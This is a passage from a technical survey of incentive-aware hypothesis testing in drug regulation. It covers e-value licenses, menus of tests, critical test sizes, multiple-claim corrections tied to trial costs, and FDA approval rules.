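2. If no bad product is profitable under any license, the average of f(Z) is at most c for every bad product, so the average of E is at most 1. A license cannot be negative, so E is an e-value.

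With ordinary approval, E equals b/c with probability α and zero otherwise. Its average is αb/c, and requiring this to be at most 1 gives the deterrence condition α ≤ c/b.

A bad product's average score must be at most 1 however its data are distributed, including at every possible noise level. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that this requirement can fail if the regulator lets applicants state the noise level themselves. Suppose a company claims a true effect of 1 and a standard error of 0.8, and receives a license based on the likelihood ratio for those figures. If the drug has no effect and the standard error is really 1, the average score is 1.55, so the company gets back $15.5 million on average from a $10 million trial.

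### Which menu to offer

In their first theorem about menus, Bates and colleagues show that a menu is maximin optimal if and only if it makes bad products unprofitable. Maximin is the minimax criterion applied to gains instead of losses, so an optimal menu gives the regulator the highest worst-case payoff. As with a single test, a menu that deters bad products guarantees the regulator a payoff of at least zero, but the guarantee fails if even one license on the menu makes a bad product profitable.

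Many menus pass this test, including an empty one. The second theorem identifies the best menu, assuming that the regulator's value from a good product rises linearly with the profit the license allows. That menu contains every license whose average is at most c for every bad product.

1. Under any deterrent menu, only owners of good products apply.
2. Each of them picks the license with the highest average profit.
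3. Because the regulator's value rises linearly with that profit, the same license is also best for the regulator.
4. Adding licenses to the menu can only raise the highest average available.

The full menu therefore does at least as well as any other deterrent menu for every mix of applicants, so the regulator needs no prior to choose it. Although the menu is infinite, it is easy to run, because the applicant proposes a license and the regulator checks that its average value for a bad product is no more than c.

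Linear value is a strong assumption. Bates and colleagues defend it by arguing that a drug's benefit to public health may grow roughly in proportion to its profits, since both depend on how well the drug works and how many people take it. But a company can raise its profits by raising the drug's price, without helping more patients.

Even at a fixed price, the first patients to get a drug may be those who need it most. Suppose the effective drug in the table could earn $200 million. The first $12 million of sales would provide half of the total benefit to patients, and the first $100 million would provide 90%. The company prefers the all-or-nothing license, which gives patients 50% of the total benefit on average. The graded license would give them about 62%, because some patients would get the drug whatever the result. This regulator would do better to offer only the graded license, which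 the company would still accept.

Bates and colleagues show that, even if the regulator's value isn't linear, the full menu attracts the largest number of good applicants and gives them the largest licenses on average. They expect both to be reasonable indicators of the regulator's value, which is plausible when sales rise with the number of patients helped.

### Why applicants choose a classical test

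Every product has a maximum possible profit, R. R replaces b in the earlier formulas, but the regulator doesn't need to know it. A license for more than R is worth no more than one for R, so the applicant wants to maximize the average of the license amount or R, whichever is smaller.

The applicant can treat the trial cost c as a budget. Each dollar of license after a given result uses up budget in proportion to the chance that a bad product gets that result, and returns money in proportion to the chance that a good product gets it. In the three-result trial, a dollar of license after a good result uses 5 cents of the budget and returns 50 cents to the owner of an effective drug. A dollar after a fair result uses 25 cents and returns 30, and a dollar after a poor result uses 70 cents and returns 20.

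If the drug could earn $200 million, the company spends the whole budget on the good result, because 5% of $200 million is $10 million. If the drug could earn only $100 million, the good result uses $5 million, and the company spends the other $5 million on a $20 million license after a fair result. It then averages $56 million, slightly more than under the graded license.

When results vary continuously, the applicant sets the license to R for the results with the highest likelihood ratios, continuing down the ranking until the budget runs out. A bad product then has a chance c/R of earning R. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), this is the most powerful test of size c/R. A self-interested applicant therefore chooses a classical test whose size depends on the applicant's costs and profits.

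The table shows this for a $10 million trial with a normally distributed estimate and a drug whose true effect is one standard error. The last two columns give average earnings before subtracting the trial cost.

| License if the trial succeeds | Size of test | Chance of passing | Earnings if the drug can earn $50 million | Earnings if the drug can earn $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 56% | $28 million | $28 million |
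| $200 million | 5% | 26% | $13 million | $52 million |
| $500 million | 2% | 15% | $7 million | $73 million |
| $1 billion | 1% | 9% | $5 million | $46 million |

Each company earns the most by choosing the license that matches what its drug can earn. The company with the smaller market (R/c = 5) chooses the 20% test, and the company with the larger market (R/c = 50) chooses the 2% test. A drug with no effect never earns more than the $10 million cost on average, whichever license its owner picks. Under a 5% test with no cap on profit, the same drug would earn $25 million on average in the larger market.

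The stricter test in the larger market also leads to fewer approvals of effective drugs. With the ten-to-one ratio of benefit to harm that Bates and colleagues use for severe diseases, the regulator would do better with the 5% test than with the menu unless ineffective drugs outnumbered effective ones by more than about 23 to one. With their ratio for milder diseases, the menu is better once ineffective drugs outnumber effective ones by about 1.3 to one.

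In this example, the choice of license reveals R but not how well the drug works, because the best cutoff is the same for any positive effect. Ramdas shows that a regulator who tried to learn the effect by offering a likelihood-ratio license for each effect a company could claim would reward exaggeration. If the true effect is one standard error and nothing limits what the drug can earn, an honest claim returns 2.7 times the trial cost on average, and a claim of twice the true effect returns 7.4 times.

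Ramdas constructs other menus under which a company earns the most by making the honest claim, even if it doesn't know how noisy its data will be. These menus work only if the company can earn everything the license allows, so a company whose drug has a limited market could still have a reason to misstate the drug's effect.

### Separating promising products from long shots

When applicants are unsure whether their products work, the regulator would like to use a looser test for a promising drug than for one that is unlikely to work. But if it asked companies how promising their drugs were, every company would call its drug promising.

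In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi and colleagues calculate how much the best test can vary with a product's chance of being good. They suppose that a good product has a true effect of one standard error and that the regulator wants at most 25% of approved products to be bad. A product with a 70% chance of being good should then face a test with a 74% false positive rate. The rate should be 18% for a product with a 50% chance and 2% for one with a 30% chance.

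To get applicants to reveal these chances, the regulator offers a menu of tests, each with its own reward and entry price. Suppose approval is worth $100 million and a trial costs $5 million. Half of the companies have drugs with a 50% chance of working, and the other half have drugs with a 30% chance. The regulator offers a strict test at no extra charge and a looser test for an extra $25 million.

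| Option | Price of entry | Average profit, 30% chance | Average profit, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25% test | $5 million | $1.3 million | $4.0 million |
| 17.6% test | $30 million | −$1.9 million | $5.2 million |

Companies with the more promising drugs pay for the looser test, and the others choose the strict one. A company that knows its drug is ineffective would lose money on either test. From 100 companies of each kind, the regulator approves about 31 effective drugs and 10 ineffective ones, which meets the 25% limit.

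If the regulator had to use one test for everyone and keep to the same limit, it would choose a size of about 7.1% and approve only 26 effective drugs. With a $5 million trial, a company with a drug it knows to be useless would also make $2.1 million on average under that test, so the regulator would also need to charge a fee.

Shi and colleagues prove a general result about which menus separate applicants. An applicant's average profit from any one option falls in a straight line as the probability that its product is bad rises. If we draw this line for each option, every applicant picks the option whose line is highest at the applicant's own probability. A menu separates applicants exactly when it meets two conditions. Its lines must be tangents to a falling convex curve, each touching the curve at the probability for which the regulator intended that option. The curve must also stay at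 or above zero, so that all the intended applicants take part.

With such a menu, the regulator does as well as if it knew what each applicant knows, and it doesn't need to know how many applicants of each kind there are. If the regulator sets the rewards, it can make the extra cost of the menu, compared with offering everyone the option meant for the least promising applicants, as small as it likes. Applicants with promising products gain mainly from the looser tests, which also help the regulator.

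The market usually determines the reward for an approved drug, so the regulator would have to vary the price of entry, for example by requiring a down payment or a more expensive trial. Varying only the price limits which applicants the regulator can separate. Beyond some false positive rate, loosening the test raises a bad drug's chance of approval more than a good one's, so the companies willing to pay most for a looser test are those with the least promising drugs. In this example that happens at about 31%, so the regulator could not offer the 74% test to the most promising applicants.

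The regulator also has to know how powerful the test is. Shi and colleagues design a menu for a true effect of one standard error and then vary the effect. The share of bad approvals barely exceeds the limit if good products are slightly better than assumed, but can exceed it by much more if they are worse, mainly among applicants who chose loose tests. Shi and colleagues therefore suggest designing the menu for the weakest plausible effect.

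Overconfident applicants are another risk, because the menu lets them choose loose tests. Suppose 100 companies each believe their drug has a 50% chance of working, but only five of the drugs work. The companies would choose the 17.6% test, and the regulator would approve about 17 ineffective drugs, compared with about 7 under the single test.

### Enforcing the cap

A license deters bad applicants only if the regulator can enforce its profit limit. If a company could choose the $50 million license with its 20% test and then earn $500 million, a drug with no effect would bring in $100 million on average from a $10 million trial. Few regulators have the power to prevent this. The FDA, whose approval rules Bates and colleagues also check for deterrence, does not cap prices or profits. A regulator without that power still has to estimate the benefit of approval.

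Bates and colleagues argue that caps need not reduce the profits of good products, because the e-values for such products tend to grow exponentially with the number of patients. If a drug's average benefit is a fifth of the standard deviation between patients, a typical likelihood ratio is about 55 after 200 patients and about 3,000 after 400. A company could therefore choose a trial large enough that its license would almost always cover everything the drug could earn. Caps need not discourage good applicants, then, but the regulator would still need the legal power to impose them.

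Caps are easier to enforce when the regulator hands out the reward itself. *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts* (Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of an online platform that divides its traffic among competing apps according to test results. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) models AI providers who decide whether to enter a regulated market.

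With many applicants, making bad products unprofitable doesn't by itself limit how much of the reward goes to them. If a platform refunded exactly what each applicant had spent, no bad applicant would profit. But if 90% of applicants had bad products and all had spent the same amount, 90% of the reward would go to bad products. Chugg and colleagues design allocations that limit this share as well. They also find that when the total reward is fixed, an applicant with strong evidence may still lose money, because competitors whose evidence grows faster can receive nearly all of the reward.

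### Do e-values cost power?

A regulator that replaced p-values with a standard e-value could lose a lot of power. For a drug with a true effect of one standard error, a 5% test has 26% power. Approving the drug only when the likelihood ratio reached 20 would reduce the power to about 0.6%. This rule would approve only about 0.02% of drugs with no effect, so most of the permitted 5% error rate would go unused.

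Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that statisticians usually choose e-values to maximize the average logarithm of the score for good products, rather than power. This choice suits evidence that builds up over several studies, because researchers can combine e-values by multiplying them. An all-or-nothing e-value is risky for that purpose, since a single zero makes the combined e-value zero, whatever the other studies show. But any classical test can be written as an all-or-nothing e-value, so switching to e-values need not reduce power, as *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022) also points out.

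Under the full menu, the applicant chooses the kind of e-value. If the drug could earn $200 million and the trial costs $10 million, the all-or-nothing license brings in about $52 million on average and the likelihood-ratio license about $27 million. A risk-neutral applicant therefore chooses the all-or-nothing license, which keeps the full power of the classical test. Koning derives the same choice for anyone who gains nothing from evidence beyond a fixed level, just as a company gains nothing from a license above R.

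A risk-averse applicant may prefer a graded license, which pays less on average but is less likely to leave it with nothing. In a trial with several stages, even a risk-neutral applicant may avoid betting everything on the first stage. Bates and colleagues let the applicant carry its license forward, multiplying the license by a new e-value after each stage.

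## Good products that a strict threshold keeps out

Few regulators can offer applicants a menu of tests, so most use the same false-positive rate for everyone. A rate low enough to deter owners of bad products can also deter owners of good products that are only slightly better than the status quo or would earn little.

### Applicants who choose the size of their trial

Hossain and colleagues count these lost products as errors. In their model, quality μ is the share of patients for whom a drug works, and μ_b is the same share for the current treatment. As in the basic model, the company knows μ and the size of the test before it decides whether to apply. It also chooses the number of patients to enroll, n, within set limits. A trial costs c₀ plus k per patient, and approval is worth b.

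The regulator wants to minimize a weighted sum of two error rates. One is the share of bad products that it approves. The other is the share of good products that it doesn't approve, including those whose owners never apply.

A drug passes with probability

Φ( [√n(μ − μ_b) − zσ_b] / σ ),

where z is the test's cutoff in standard errors (1.64 for a 5% test), and σ and σ_b are the standard deviations of one patient's result with the new drug and the current treatment. Extra patients raise a good drug's chance of passing and lower a bad drug's. Owners of bad drugs therefore choose the smallest trial allowed, which is the cheapest and also gives luck the largest role. Owners of good drugs add patients until the next one costs more than it adds to expected revenue.

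Suppose the current treatment works in 50% of patients. A trial costs $5 million plus $50,000 per patient and must enroll between 100 and 3,000 patients, so the cheapest trial costs $10 million. Approval is worth $200 million. The table shows which drugs are worth testing and what companies do with drugs that work in 52% and 55% of patients.

| Size of test | Weakest drug worth testing | 52% drug | 55% drug |
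|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52.7% | Company stays out | 1,290 patients, 90% chance of approval |
| 5% | 50.0% | 750 patients, 29% chance | 920 patients, 92% chance |
| 10% | 48.2% | 1,020 patients, 50% chance | 750 patients, 93% chance |

The second column shows what Hossain and colleagues call the participation threshold. Under the 1% test, a drug has to be almost three percentage points better than the current treatment before its owner will test it.

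### The critical size

The critical size, written α̂, is the size at which the participation threshold equals the quality of the current treatment. Hossain and colleagues find it by computer search, but a short calculation also gives it. If μ equals μ_b, the formula above reduces to Φ(−z), which is α, however many patients the company enrolls. Extra patients would only add to the cost, so the owner of such a drug runs the smallest trial and breaks even when αb = c₀ + kn_min. Therefore

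α̂ = (c₀ + kn_min)/b.

This is the ratio c/b, where c is the cost of the smallest permitted trial. In the example, it is $10 million divided by $200 million, or 5%.

When the test's size is below α̂, only drugs better than the current treatment are worth testing, so the regulator approves no bad ones. Raising the size towards α̂ keeps false approvals at zero and reduces the number of good drugs that patients miss. Some good drugs that would not have been tested now enter and have some chance of approval, and those already entering become more likely to pass.

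A looser test can make drugs already entering more likely to pass, even if companies respond by running smaller trials. When the test's size rises from 1% to 5%, the owner of the 55% drug cuts its trial from 1,290 patients to 920, but its chance of approval still rises. Under the looser test, raising that chance by another percentage point takes fewer additional patients, so the company uses only part of the relaxation to save money.

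α̂ therefore weakly dominates any smaller size, meaning that it never does worse and usually does better. The result holds for any mix of products and any weights on the two errors, so even a regulator that cares far more about false approvals than about missed drugs has no reason to go below α̂. The result assumes that companies know how good their drugs are. If some companies are unsure or overconfident, a test at α̂ will let in some bad drugs.

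Suppose companies own 100 drugs of the 52% kind and 100 of the 55% kind.

| Size of test | Good drugs whose owners stay out | Good drugs refused | Good drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 5% | 0 | 79 | 121 |
| 10% | 0 | 57 | 143 |

Raising the threshold from 1% to 5% gains 31 good drugs without adding any false approvals. Raising it to 10% gains another 22, but it also makes it worthwhile for companies to test drugs slightly worse than the current treatment. A drug that works in 49% of patients has about a 7% chance of passing a 100-patient trial. If the regulator weighs bad approvals and missed good drugs equally, going to 10% is a mistake when companies own more than about 310 such drugs.

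The model measures false approvals as a share of all bad products, so a large increase in bad ideas doesn't by itself raise the regulator's loss. A regulator worried about such an increase has to put more weight on false approvals. With enough weight, α̂ can be the best test size, because the model counts approving a barely bad drug as a full mistake. Tetenov's Bayesian regulator, whose losses are proportional to the harm, always prefers a test looser than α̂.

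A slight error in α̂ does limited damage. Hossain and colleagues argue that small errors in estimated costs and revenue move the participation threshold by a proportionally small amount. If the regulator in the example thought approval was worth $250 million, it would set the size at 4% and keep out drugs that work in less than 50.5% of patients. If it thought approval was worth $160 million, it would set the size at 6.25% and attract drugs that work in as few as 49.4%.

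### Products that would earn little

Revenue often differs between drugs by much more than these estimation errors. The next table shows a 1% test in three markets, with the same trial costs as before.

| Value of approval | Critical size | Weakest drug worth testing under a 1% test |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 50.0% |
| $200 million | 5% | 52.7% |
| $50 million | 20% | 55.8% |

The 1% test is right for the largest market, but in the smallest market it keeps out every drug that is less than about six percentage points better than the current treatment. A 20% test would deter applicants with bad drugs there just as well.

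Hossain and colleagues suggest either raising the threshold selectively or subsidizing trials. For the $200 million market, a grant of $8 million per trial would cut the cost of the smallest trial to $2 million and the critical size to 1%. All good drugs would then be worth testing under the 1% test, but bad ones still would not.

But a flat grant does little for the 52% drug. Its owner would now apply, but would run the smallest trial and have less than a 3% chance of approval, compared with 29% under a 5% test with no grant. Paying 80% of all trial costs would also bring the critical size to 1%, and it would make extra patients cheap for the company, so the owner of the 52% drug would enroll the full 3,000 patients and pass about 45% of the time. This would cost the public $124 million. Varying the size of the test is much cheaper, where the regulator can do so.

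Chugg and colleagues describe related work by Artola Velasco and colleagues in which the company revises its beliefs as it goes. The regulator pays a fraction of the cost of experiments and chooses that fraction to maximize social welfare.

### Why the visible failures can mislead

In the table of 200 good drugs, loosening the test from 1% to 5% reduces the number that patients miss from 110 to 79. A regulator that sees only applications would wrongly conclude that the looser test does worse, because it refuses 79 of 200 applicants instead of 10 of 100. The failure rate among applicants with good drugs rises from 10% to about 40% because the owners of the 52% drugs, who stayed out under the 1% test, now apply.

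Hossain and colleagues find the same effect in a simulation. The current treatment works in 50% of patients, and the quality of new drugs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of four percentage points, cut off at 40% and 70%. They track the share of all good drugs that enter and fail as they loosen the test towards α̂.

When the curve centers on 53%, many good drugs are only slightly better than the current treatment, and the share of good drugs that enter and fail rises as the test loosens. When it centers on 62%, that share rises and then falls, because few weak drugs remain to enter and the stronger ones keep becoming more likely to pass. When it centers on 67%, that share falls throughout. The total share of good drugs that go unapproved does not rise in any of these cases.

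The regulator can't judge a change in the threshold by the failure rate among applicants, because a stricter test can lower that rate by discouraging companies with weaker good products from applying. To see this loss, the regulator needs information about products that were never submitted, such as drugs that companies shelved after encouraging early trials.

### Matching the test to the trial

Hossain and colleagues' regulator uses the same type I error rate for every trial, so it has to base that rate on the cheapest trial allowed, not a more typical one. In the example, a 700-patient trial costs $40 million, or 20% of what approval is worth. If the regulator set the rate at 20% and let companies enroll as few as 100 patients, they could expect to profit from testing any drug that worked in more than about 46% of patients.

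A drug that works in 47% of patients has less than a 1% chance of passing the 20% test with 700 patients, but more than a 7% chance with 100.

Tetenov's rule avoids this problem by setting the test's size at c/b for the trial the applicant actually runs. Under this rule, a company with 100 patients faces a 5% test, and one with 700 patients faces a 20% test. A company whose drug is no better than the current treatment breaks even at every trial size, because each extra dollar it spends on the trial raises its expected revenue by a dollar.

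Under this rule, the regulator would approve about 183 of the 200 good drugs, compared with 121 under a flat 5% test. The owner of the 52% drug would enroll about 1,370 patients, face a 37% test and pass 87% of the time. The owner of the 55% drug would enroll about 680, face a test of just under 20% and pass 96% of the time. Tests this loose are safe only because the trials are so expensive, so the regulator has to verify that the company spent the money.

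The regulator may still want to depart from the rule for some trial designs. Tetenov notes that the regulator could be stricter with certain trials to push companies towards better ones. Tetenov's lecture slides also describe the opposite temptation, to accept less precise trials so that more applicants find it worthwhile to enter. These competing reasons make it hard to prove that the rule is the best available when companies can design trials freely.

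When companies can choose between two trial designs, Tetenov's proof that no other rule dominates this one relies on different applicants needing different trials. Suppose companies can enroll either 100 or 700 patients. A company certain that its drug works in 50.5% of patients would make about $16 million on average from the larger trial and only $2 million from the smaller one, because a small advantage shows up only in precise data.

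Another company might think its drug has a 20% chance of working in 70% of patients and an 80% chance of working in only 40%. A trial of 100 patients is enough to tell these two possibilities apart, so the smaller trial makes the company about $30 million on average, while the larger one would only recover its cost. If the regulator made either test stricter, it would lose some good applications that it couldn't get back through the other test.

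## Applications that make several claims at once

So far each application has made one claim, that a single product is better than the status quo. Many real applications make several. A company may seek approval for a drug in both children and adults, a trial may compare several drugs with one placebo group, and most trials measure more than one outcome. Each extra claim gives a worthless product another chance to pass by luck.

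The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a guidance document for drug companies, shows how testing more outcomes raises the chance that an ineffective drug passes. Suppose each test has a 2.5% chance of passing such a drug, and success on any one outcome is enough. If the outcomes are independent, the drug's chance of passing is about 5% with two outcomes, 7% with three and 22% with ten. The chance grows more slowly if the outcomes tend to move together.

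The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the size of the test by the number of claims. With ten claims, a 2.5% test becomes a 0.25% test for each claim. The ten chances of a false pass then add up to 2.5%, so the chance of at least one false pass is no higher than that. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate, and the FDA wants companies to keep it at or below 2.5% using a method they specify in advance.

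But a good drug that would pass a 2.5% test 80% of the time passes a 0.25% test only about half the time.

### Which claims belong together?

If a company tests ten worthless drugs in ten separate trials, each at the 2.5% level, an average of 0.25 drugs win approval. The average is the same if it tests all ten in one trial, with each drug still tested at the 2.5% level. The Bonferroni correction would normally apply only to the single trial, and the error rates alone don't explain why.

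Viviano and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who makes more decisions is more likely to make at least one mistake, but that this doesn't determine whether they should make each decision differently.

Researchers disagree about when to correct for multiple testing. Molloy, White and colleagues argue in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* (2022) that trials of distinct treatments shouldn't need a correction merely because they share a control group. The FDA's guidance leaves open how to treat trials that evaluate several different drugs for one disease under a common plan.

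Researchers also differ in whether they correct for multiple comparisons. *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials* (Lee, Jacques and colleagues, 2025) reviewed British trials with three or more treatment groups. Of the 90 that analyzed efficacy, 33 corrected for multiple comparisons and 34 didn't mention the issue. Corrections were somewhat more common in trials of distinct treatments than in trials of closely related ones, the opposite of what Molloy and colleagues' argument would suggest, though the numbers are small. In *Prevalence of Multiplicity and Appropriate Adjustments Among Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trials*, 85 of 300 trials corrected for all their primary analyses. In economics, Viviano and colleagues find that the share of experimental papers with some correction in five leading journals rose from zero in 2010 to 39% in 2020.

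### Who pays for the extra chances?

Viviano and colleagues base the correction on the applicant's incentives. In their model, the applicant chooses which claims to test and how, and pays the total cost C. The claims concern different treatments or patient groups, and the regulator can approve each separately. In the simplest version, each approval is worth b to the applicant.

If an applicant tests m borderline claims at size α, it expects αm approvals, worth αmb. Applying doesn't pay if this is no more than C, so the deterrence condition becomes

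α ≤ C/(mb).

With one claim, this is the familiar c/b. With more, it depends on how C changes with m. Suppose each approval is worth $200 million and a trial of one claim costs $10 million. The table shows what happens to an applicant whose claims are all worthless.

| Claims | Average revenue under 5% tests | Profit if the trial costs $10 million in total | Size that deters | Profit if it costs $10 million per claim | Size that deters |
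|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $0 | 5% | $0 | 5% |
| 2 | $20 million | $10 million | 2.5% | $0 | 5% |
| 10 | $100 million | $90 million | 0.5% | $0 | 5% |

When the total cost is fixed, an applicant can raise its chance of an approval by adding claims at no extra cost. The regulator needs exactly the Bonferroni correction to remove that advantage. When cost grows in proportion to the number of claims, no correction is necessary. An applicant with ten worthless claims still has a 40% chance of at least one approval, but it must spend $100 million on them.

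Ten separate trials can differ from one trial with ten claims because the separate trials usually cost more. By the same reasoning, a regulator should correct for multiple testing across separate studies only if running one makes the others cheaper.

With a fixed cost, the correction also discourages applicants from adding worthless claims to a good application. Suppose a company has one drug with a true effect of two standard errors and another with no effect. Under uncorrected 5% tests, adding the worthless drug raises the company's average revenue from $128 million to $138 million. With the correction, adding it lowers average revenue to $108 million, because the good drug must then pass a test at the 2.5% level.

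### Applications that mix good and bad claims

A good claim might make it worthwhile for an applicant to run a trial that also gives a harmful product a chance of approval, so deterring applicants whose claims are all bad isn't enough to protect the regulator. Viviano and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the regulator still doesn't lose on average.

Suppose a $10 million trial has to cover two patient groups, with a 2.5% test for each, and the drug is one standard error worse than the status quo in the first group. It passes that group's test only 0.15% of the time. The company breaks even only if the drug is at least 0.3 standard errors better than the status quo in the second group. At 0.3, the regulator's expected gain from the second group is about nine times its expected loss from the first.

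Many stricter rules also protect the regulator, but when an application makes several claims, no single rule is best for every applicant. Viviano and colleagues therefore give the regulator a second aim of encouraging research when every claim is good. Testing each claim separately at size C/(mb) achieves both aims, however much weight the regulator puts on the second. It makes bad applications unprofitable without discouraging any applicant whose claims are all good.

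Under the second aim, the regulator places no value on research that mixes good and bad claims, although many real applications probably contain both. Viviano and colleagues need a restriction like this because a regulator that valued mixed research highly enough would approve everything to encourage it.

### How costs grow in practice

Viviano and colleagues take their drug trial costs from *Key cost drivers of pharmaceutical clinical trials in the United States* (Sertkaya, Wong and colleagues, 2016), which drew on commercial databases. The data cover 31,000 American trials between 2004 and 2012. The average phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually precedes an application for approval, cost $19.9 million. About 46% of that was fixed, and the rest depended on the number of patients or trial sites.

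Viviano and colleagues assume that the average trial tests three subgroups. If the patients for one subgroup cost one unit, three subgroups cost three units, or 54% of the total, so the fixed costs are about 2.56 units. A trial with one claim costs 3.56 units. The size for one claim should therefore be multiplied by

(1 + 2.56/m)/3.56.

The estimates for development economics come from funding proposals submitted between 2009 and 2021 to the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research center that funds trials of anti-poverty programs. Costs rise much more slowly there, by 0.13% to 0.22% for each 1% increase in the number of treatments. If the increase is 0.15%, a study with ten treatments costs only about 41% more than a study with one.

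The table compares the resulting sizes per claim, starting from a 5% test for one claim and using the 0.15% figure for economics.

| Claims | Cost proportional to claims | Drug trials | Development economics | Fixed cost (Bonferroni) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 5% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

On these estimates, the usual corrections are too strict for drug trials and about right for development economics, where most papers made no correction even in 2020. A good drug that would pass a 5% test 80% of the time would pass the 1.8% test about 65% of the time, but the Bonferroni test only 46% of the time.

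The drug figures assume that each new claim requires additional patients. If a company divides its existing patients into ten groups, its costs hardly change, and the same formula gives the full Bonferroni correction. More patients per claim justify a larger test size. If the size for a single claim is 2.5%, a trial with two claims should test each at about 1.2% when each group has half the usual number of patients, and at about 2.3% when each has twice the usual number.

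The cost argument also supports a middle position in the dispute over shared control groups. Suppose all costs are for patients, and a trial of one drug spends $5 million on the treatment group and $5 million on the control group. Testing ten drugs against one control group then costs $55 million instead of $100 million. The size for each drug should fall in proportion, from 5% to 2.75%, which is a much milder correction than Bonferroni's 0.5%.

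A weakness of the J-PAL estimates as a guide to incentives is that they come from requests for funding, while the model assumes that researchers bear the cost of their studies. The extra work or a lower chance of winning the grant may deter a researcher from adding a treatment, and neither has to grow at the same rate as the budget.

### When one success is enough

The formula assumes that the tenth approval is worth as much as the first. But a small company might need just one approval to survive and gain little from more. Viviano and colleagues show that if one or more approvals are worth b in total, regardless of how many, deterring an applicant whose claims are all bad requires keeping its chance of at least one approval at or below C/b. This limits the family-wise error rate, so the model can justify the FDA's target for such applicants.

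Making several claims at once doesn't always justify a stricter test for each. Suppose the claims are independent and the applicant earns $200 million if at least one is approved, however many are. If ten claims cost $10 million in total, each should be tested at about the 0.5% level, as under Bonferroni. If they cost $10 million each, the applicant spends $100 million and needs a 50% chance of at least one approval to break even. Each claim can then be tested at the 6.7% level, which is looser than the 5% level for a single claim costing $10 million.

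When every approval adds b, limiting the family-wise error rate isn't quite enough to deter worthless applications. The Holm procedure, a popular refinement of Bonferroni that the FDA's guidance also describes, tests the claim with the stronger evidence at 2.5% and, if it passes, tests the other at 5%. The chance of any false pass stays below 5%. But two independent worthless claims bring in $10.25 million on average, slightly more than the $10 million cost of the trial, because once one claim passes by luck, the other only has to meet the looser 5% threshold.

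Approvals can also be worth more together. Suppose one approval is worth $200 million but two are worth $1 billion, perhaps because doctors prefer a drug they can give to all their patients. If the two results are independent, a company with two worthless claims earns about $10.4 million on average under 2.5% tests. If the claims always pass or fail together, it earns $25 million on average. The regulator then has to know how closely the results are related, which it doesn't need to know when each approval adds the same amount.

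A cautious regulator can set b high enough that no combination of approvals is worth more than b per approval. Viviano and colleagues prove that the simple formula then still protects the regulator, although the test may be stricter than necessary.

### Several outcomes but one decision

When a trial measures several outcomes of one drug, the regulator often has only one decision to make. Correcting separate tests may then be the wrong approach. In an earlier version of the model by Viviano and colleagues, the recommendation is to combine the outcomes into a single index and test that.

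If the outcomes are noisy measures of the same thing, the index should give more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose a trial measures pain in two independent ways, and the drug's true effect is 1.5 standard errors on each. If passing either of two 2.5% tests is enough for approval, the drug has a 54% chance of being approved. With one 5% test of the average, it has a 68% chance. A useless drug is about equally likely to be approved under either rule.

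If the outcomes matter for different reasons, the weights should reflect how much each one matters to patients. A drug that relieves pain but causes strokes could pass a rule that requires success on either pain or strokes. An index with suitable weights would count the strokes against it.

For some diseases, a drug must be shown to improve every outcome. Each added outcome then gives a worthless drug another way to fail, so the rule needs no correction for testing several outcomes.

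### What the regulator has to find out

Viviano and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to disclose their fixed and variable costs, which often appear in contracts with the hospitals or research firms that run the trials.

Basing the correction on the number of claims alone would be simpler but easier to exploit. A company could run one trial with ten claims and report it as ten trials. In the fixed-cost example, it would face ten tests at the 5% level after spending only $10 million, and would expect to make $90 million from worthless products. A regulator could use chemical formulas to spot the same drug in several applications, but would find it harder to tell that trials of different drugs had shared costs.

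Viviano and colleagues also assume that approvals worth more to the company bring proportionally more benefit to patients. If this is false, the profit from a drug that is barely better than the status quo might cover the cost of a trial that also tests a harmful one, and their guarantee that the regulator avoids a loss no longer holds.

A Bayesian regulator might avoid corrections for multiple claims by approving each claim that has a high enough posterior probability of being good. Viviano and colleagues note that limiting the false discovery rate can be equivalent to this rule, but that the argument for the rule is just as strong with a single claim. They therefore see the argument as supporting Bayesian methods in general, not as a solution to the problem of multiple claims. A Bayesian regulator would still have to consider the applicant's costs when choosing its prior, because an applicant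 that can add claims for free has little reason to leave out the bad ones.

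## What the calculation says about drug approval

The deterrence condition requires only two numbers, the trial cost and the approval benefit. Researchers have estimated both for American drugs, but their conclusions differ widely. Tetenov calculates that the right test size for an average phase 3 trial is around 15%. Bates and colleagues find that even a test at the 0.5% level barely deters bad applications for a drug that would earn $10 billion.

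### Three versions of the FDA's rule

The FDA has traditionally expected two confirmatory trials with positive results. A drug with no effect passes the usual two-sided 5% test 2.5% of the time, so its chance of passing both trials is 0.0625%.

Bates and colleagues compare this rule with two looser ones. One requires a single trial at the two-sided 1% level, in view of a 1997 law that modernized the FDA. The other approves a drug if either of two trials is significant at the usual level, so a useless drug passes with probability 1 − 0.975², or 4.94%. They assume that phase 3 testing costs $50 million in total under every rule. The table shows the average profit from testing a useless drug at different values of approval. The last column is $50 million divided by the chance of passing.

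| Rule | Chance that a useless drug passes | Worth $1 billion | Worth $10 billion | Worth $100 billion | Break-even benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million | $80 billion |
| One trial at the 1% level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million | $10 billion |
| Two trials, either significant | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion | $1 billion |

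Bates and colleagues treat profits of $1 billion to $10 billion as typical. In that range, a company under the traditional rule gets back at most 13 cents on average for each dollar it spends testing a useless drug. Some blockbusters have had sales of over $100 billion, but few drugs could earn the $80 billion in profit at which the rule stops deterring companies from testing useless drugs.

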